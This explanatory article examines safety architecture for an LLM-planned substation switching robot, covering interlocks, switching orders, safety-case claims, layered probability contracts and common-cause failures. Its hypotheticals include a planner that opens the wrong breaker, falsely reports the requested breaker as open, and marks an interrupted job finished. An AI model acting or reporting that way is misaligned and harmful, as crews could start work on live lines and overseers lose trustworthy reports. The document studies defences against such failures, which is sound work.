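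When a safety function protects people, the hardware and its failures matter as much as the geometry. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype aimed at PL d. Two identical low-cost boards process camera images independently, and each can stop a robot arm if a person comes too close. An LLM helped draft the distance rule from the text of ISO 13849 but is not used while the system runs.

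In 10,000 cycles across three scenes, the slowest took 57.66 milliseconds from image to stop signal, during which someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 9 cm. When Huang and colleagues injected faults, the boards detected a frozen AI chip in 2 milliseconds and a voltage dip in 38, but took two seconds to declare a sensor faulty, because a shorter limit would cause false alarms. The same person walks 3.2 metres in two seconds, so safety during that time depends on the second board. This redundancy helps when one board breaks, but does little when both run the same detector and overlook a crouching worker. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the system misses people, and they don't claim certification.

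### Opening the wrong breaker

Suppose breaker 2 feeds a hospital. An engineer asks the robot to open breaker 1, but the planner calls operate_switch(breaker_2, open). Nobody is near the arm, the arm moves smoothly, and the breaker is built to interrupt its load, so there is no arc. None of the layers described so far would react, and the hospital would lose power. If the robot then reported that breaker 1 was open, a crew might start work on a live line.

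An *interlock* blocks an operation until a physical condition is met. The locking bolt on switch 3 is one, and another could prevent anyone from earthing a line that still carries voltage. Interlocks work very well for conditions a sensor can measure, but a sensor can't measure whether a breaker is the one the engineer meant.

Utilities set out the intended switching steps in written orders. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure at Platte River Power Authority in Colorado, where the operator carries the order, checks the device's nameplate and location, rechecks the sequence, operates the device and confirms that it has moved. A site could enforce such an order with a small conventional controller that keeps every device locked except the one in the current step. This would prevent the robot from operating breaker 2 during another device's step, even if the planner called for it.

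Suppose the site handles 180 switch requests a year and each one unlocks a device for ten minutes. Some device is then unlocked for 30 hours a year, or 0.34% of the time. If the 15 unrequested attempts a year from the earlier estimate were spread evenly, one would coincide with an unlocked device about every 20 years. But these attempts would probably cluster during switching jobs, when staff are talking about switches. The controller would also slow an emergency isolation, so the site would need a fixed button or a remote trip for that.

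The third safeguard is a second person, who reads the nameplate through the robot's camera and compares it with the order before the handle moves. All three safeguards can stay independent of the planner, but each can unintentionally come to depend on it.

| Safeguard | Planner stays outside the safety function | Planner re-enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | a sensor measures the line directly | the interlock relies on the robot's report of a switch position |
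| Switching order | an engineer writes it and enters the device number | the LLM writes it or turns a spoken request into the unlock command |
| Second person | they see the nameplate themselves | they see only the planner's message |

The arrangement in the middle row is the most likely to go wrong. At Changzhou, an LLM already drafts repair procedures for human staff. If a planner drafted the switching orders and a busy supervisor approved them without checking the device numbers, the planner would in effect determine which breaker opens. That would probably put it back at usage level A1 in TR 5469.

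### The safety case for the substation robot

The safety case presents this evidence as a set of claims, each with its assumptions and support. At a workshop in Manchester in September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what they would expect from a safety case. According to *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), the evidence should cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, combine simulated and physical tests, and show that staff can intervene. The assumptions should be explicit, and tests must also demonstrate that the AI and the safety system are independent. At the substation, engineers could crash the planner's computer, flood the robot with commands and cut the network, and confirm each time that the bolt and the stop function still work.

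| Claim | Main assumption | Evidence | Effect of a planner update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 3 never opens under load | the current sensor is on the right line | failure-rate calculation; test with current flowing | none, if the bolt's design assumes constant attempts |
| The robot stops before it hits anyone | people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s | stopping tests; scanner certificate | none, if a separate device limits its speed |
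| Only the device in the switching order can move | the engineer entered the right number | check of every state of the controller; test at each device | none |
| No false report leads to work on a live line | staff always test for voltage | training records; spot checks | repeat the routing and reporting tests |
| The planner cannot disable a safeguard | nobody has added a new connection | inspection of wiring and access rights; fault tests | inspect again if the update changes either |

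The fourth claim is the weakest because its evidence is about people's habits, and a calculation can't show that a crew will test for voltage at the end of a night shift. Because the safety functions are separate from the planner, the first three claims can stand unchanged if the LLM's supplier releases a new version. Those three claims cover the hazards most likely to kill someone directly.

### Putting a probability on the whole system

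*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine evidence from different layers. Each layer has a contract stating the probability that its guarantee holds if its assumption holds. Each guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. For a switching job at the substation, the contracts might look like this, with illustrative probabilities.

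| Layer | Guarantee | When the facts become available | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | an authorised person gave the instruction, and the plan names the switch they meant | before the robot looks at the site | 0.992 |
| Operational | the load is off, the bay is empty and the sensors work | when the robot reaches the switch | 0.998 |
| Functional | the arm touches only that switch and stays within its force limit | while the arm moves | 0.995 |

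The first figure combines two earlier assumptions, that the planner is wrong 8% of the time and that a read-back catches 90% of its errors. The other two figures are invented.

The chance that at least one guarantee fails cannot exceed the sum of the three failure probabilities, so

P(all three hold) ≥ 1 − (0.008 + 0.002 + 0.005) = 0.985.

This bound is valid however the failures are related. With 180 switching jobs a year, it allows up to 2.7 jobs in which some guarantee fails. An exact figure needs conditional probabilities:

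P(all three hold) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU.

The second factor is the chance that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and the third is the chance that the functional guarantee holds when both others do. If rejecting vague requests also removes some awkward jobs, the second and third factors might be 0.999 and 0.996, and the product of all three would be about 0.987.

A further lower bound in the paper, which adds the probabilities of two layers failing together, is wrong because it gives too much weight to runs in which all three layers fail. In the paper's example of a care robot, this bound is 0.830, which is above the exact value of 0.826 calculated from the same inputs. The error does not affect the simple bound above.

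Even a correct bound is far too weak to show that the site meets its limit of one arc accident in 1,000 years. If any broken guarantee could cause an arc and nothing else prevented it, the three layers together could fail in no more than one of 180,000 jobs. Divided equally, that allows each layer about two failures per million jobs. Showing that a layer meets this rate with 95% confidence would take about 1.6 million error-free jobs, or 9,000 years of switching at this site. The bolt does not need such a long record because engineers can calculate its failure rate from its parts. The three-layer estimate is more useful for predicting how often the bolt will have to act.

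Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities properly for LLM agents. Each step depends on earlier ones, so the usual statistics for independent tests don't apply, and combining estimates from several layers increases the uncertainty. They call the bounds a target for certification rather than certificates a site could use today.

### When layers fail together

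Dependence between layers can help or hurt, depending on what the layers are for. Suppose two layers each fail in 1% of jobs.

| Arrangement | Failures independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| The job needs both layers to work | 1.99% of jobs fail | 1% |
| Either layer alone prevents the accident | 0.01% of jobs end in an accident | 1% |

The three contracts belong in the first row because Bensalem and colleagues count a job as safe only when every guarantee holds. They correctly note that assuming independence then makes the estimate too cautious. Backup safeguards belong in the second row, where the same assumption can make the estimated accident rate a hundred times too low.

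Functional safety engineers account for common-cause failures with a factor β, the share of failures that affect both channels at once. With a β of 5%, the two backup layers would fail together in about 0.06% of jobs, six times the rate if they failed independently. Engineers have established checklists for estimating β for two electronic channels, but not for an LLM planner and an LLM checker. β could be high for the LLM pair because both may misread the same phrase.

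Using a different LLM for each layer helps somewhat, but Bensalem and colleagues warn that large models share much of their training data and that every layer still receives the same plan. They see more promise in a motion filter whose model of the robot shares nothing with the LLM. Physical causes need the same attention, because a single storm can wet the scanner, cut the radio link and fill the control room with urgent requests within an hour.

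### Keeping the argument current

When a supplier replaces the LLM, the argument keeps its structure, but its probabilities have to be estimated again, which Bensalem and colleagues would do from new runs. To support a user-layer failure rate below 0.8% again, the site would need 373 error-free switching jobs, which would take about two years at 180 jobs a year. An operator who accepts updates every few months will therefore usually have only partial evidence for that rate, and has good reason to skip most updates.

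The continuous assurance framework from Abeywickrama and colleagues is meant to automate the record-keeping. Each claim is labelled with links to its evidence, the estimated effort of redoing that evidence, and any monitor that should watch the claim in service. After a change, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and redo the evidence for the last two groups. A claim is also reopened if confidence in it falls below a set threshold during operation.

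So far, the researchers have built only the design-time part. Their software runs the PRISM model checker whenever an engineer saves a file of formulas, then rewrites the matching part of the safety case. This prevents the copying errors and stale results that are common when people maintain safety cases by hand. But installing a new LLM doesn't trigger a new check. Someone first has to notice the change and correct the model of the robot. Many of the formulas also compute a probability without setting a pass mark. If the chance of avoiding a forbidden zone fell from 99% to 95%, the safety case diagram would change, but a person would have to decide whether the robot may still go out.

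### Are separate safeguards enough?

Supporters of independent safety functions point out that they have already worked for other complex software. The safeguard has to handle only the dangerous outcomes, and nobody has to verify the software that produces them. Benjumea and colleagues make this case for navigation programs that are not fully predictable, at least on sites where engineers can specify the hazards exactly.

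Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that safe LLM agents need at least three separate layers, because the facts about intention, site and motion become available at different times. Their proof is less decisive than it sounds because it counts any single component that checks all three in turn as three hidden layers, which makes a counterexample impossible. One layer can also be enough for a particular hazard. For example, the bolt prevents a loaded opening without information about who asked for it or why. The argument for three layers is much stronger when "safe" includes doing what the engineer meant.

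Critics doubt that safe components guarantee a safe system. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has long argued that many accidents arise from interactions between components that all work as specified. In the substation, for example, suppose the robot opens breaker 1, a worker enters the bay, and the scanner correctly stops the arm before it reaches switch 3. The planner waits, times out and marks the job finished. Staff see a finished job and a dead line, but switch 3 is still closed, so the line is not isolated even though every safeguard worked. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that they have verified the safety program in Safe-ROS but not the safety of the combined system.

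Other researchers prefer to train the model itself to behave safely, since it is the only component that deals with meaning. This could reduce wrong choices of breaker, which separate safeguards handle poorly. It would not produce the evidence that IEC 61508 requires, so for now it can reduce the number of demands on the safeguards but not replace any of them. Another complaint is that several cautious layers can block too much legitimate work, and the contracts do not limit how much they block.

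The critics are right about interactions, which is a reason to test the combinations while keeping the separation. The isolation job has five calls, and four things can interrupt it: the bolt, the scanner, the device lock and a lost radio link. An engineer can trigger each interruption during each call, in 20 trials, and check what the robot does next, what it reports and what state it leaves the line in.
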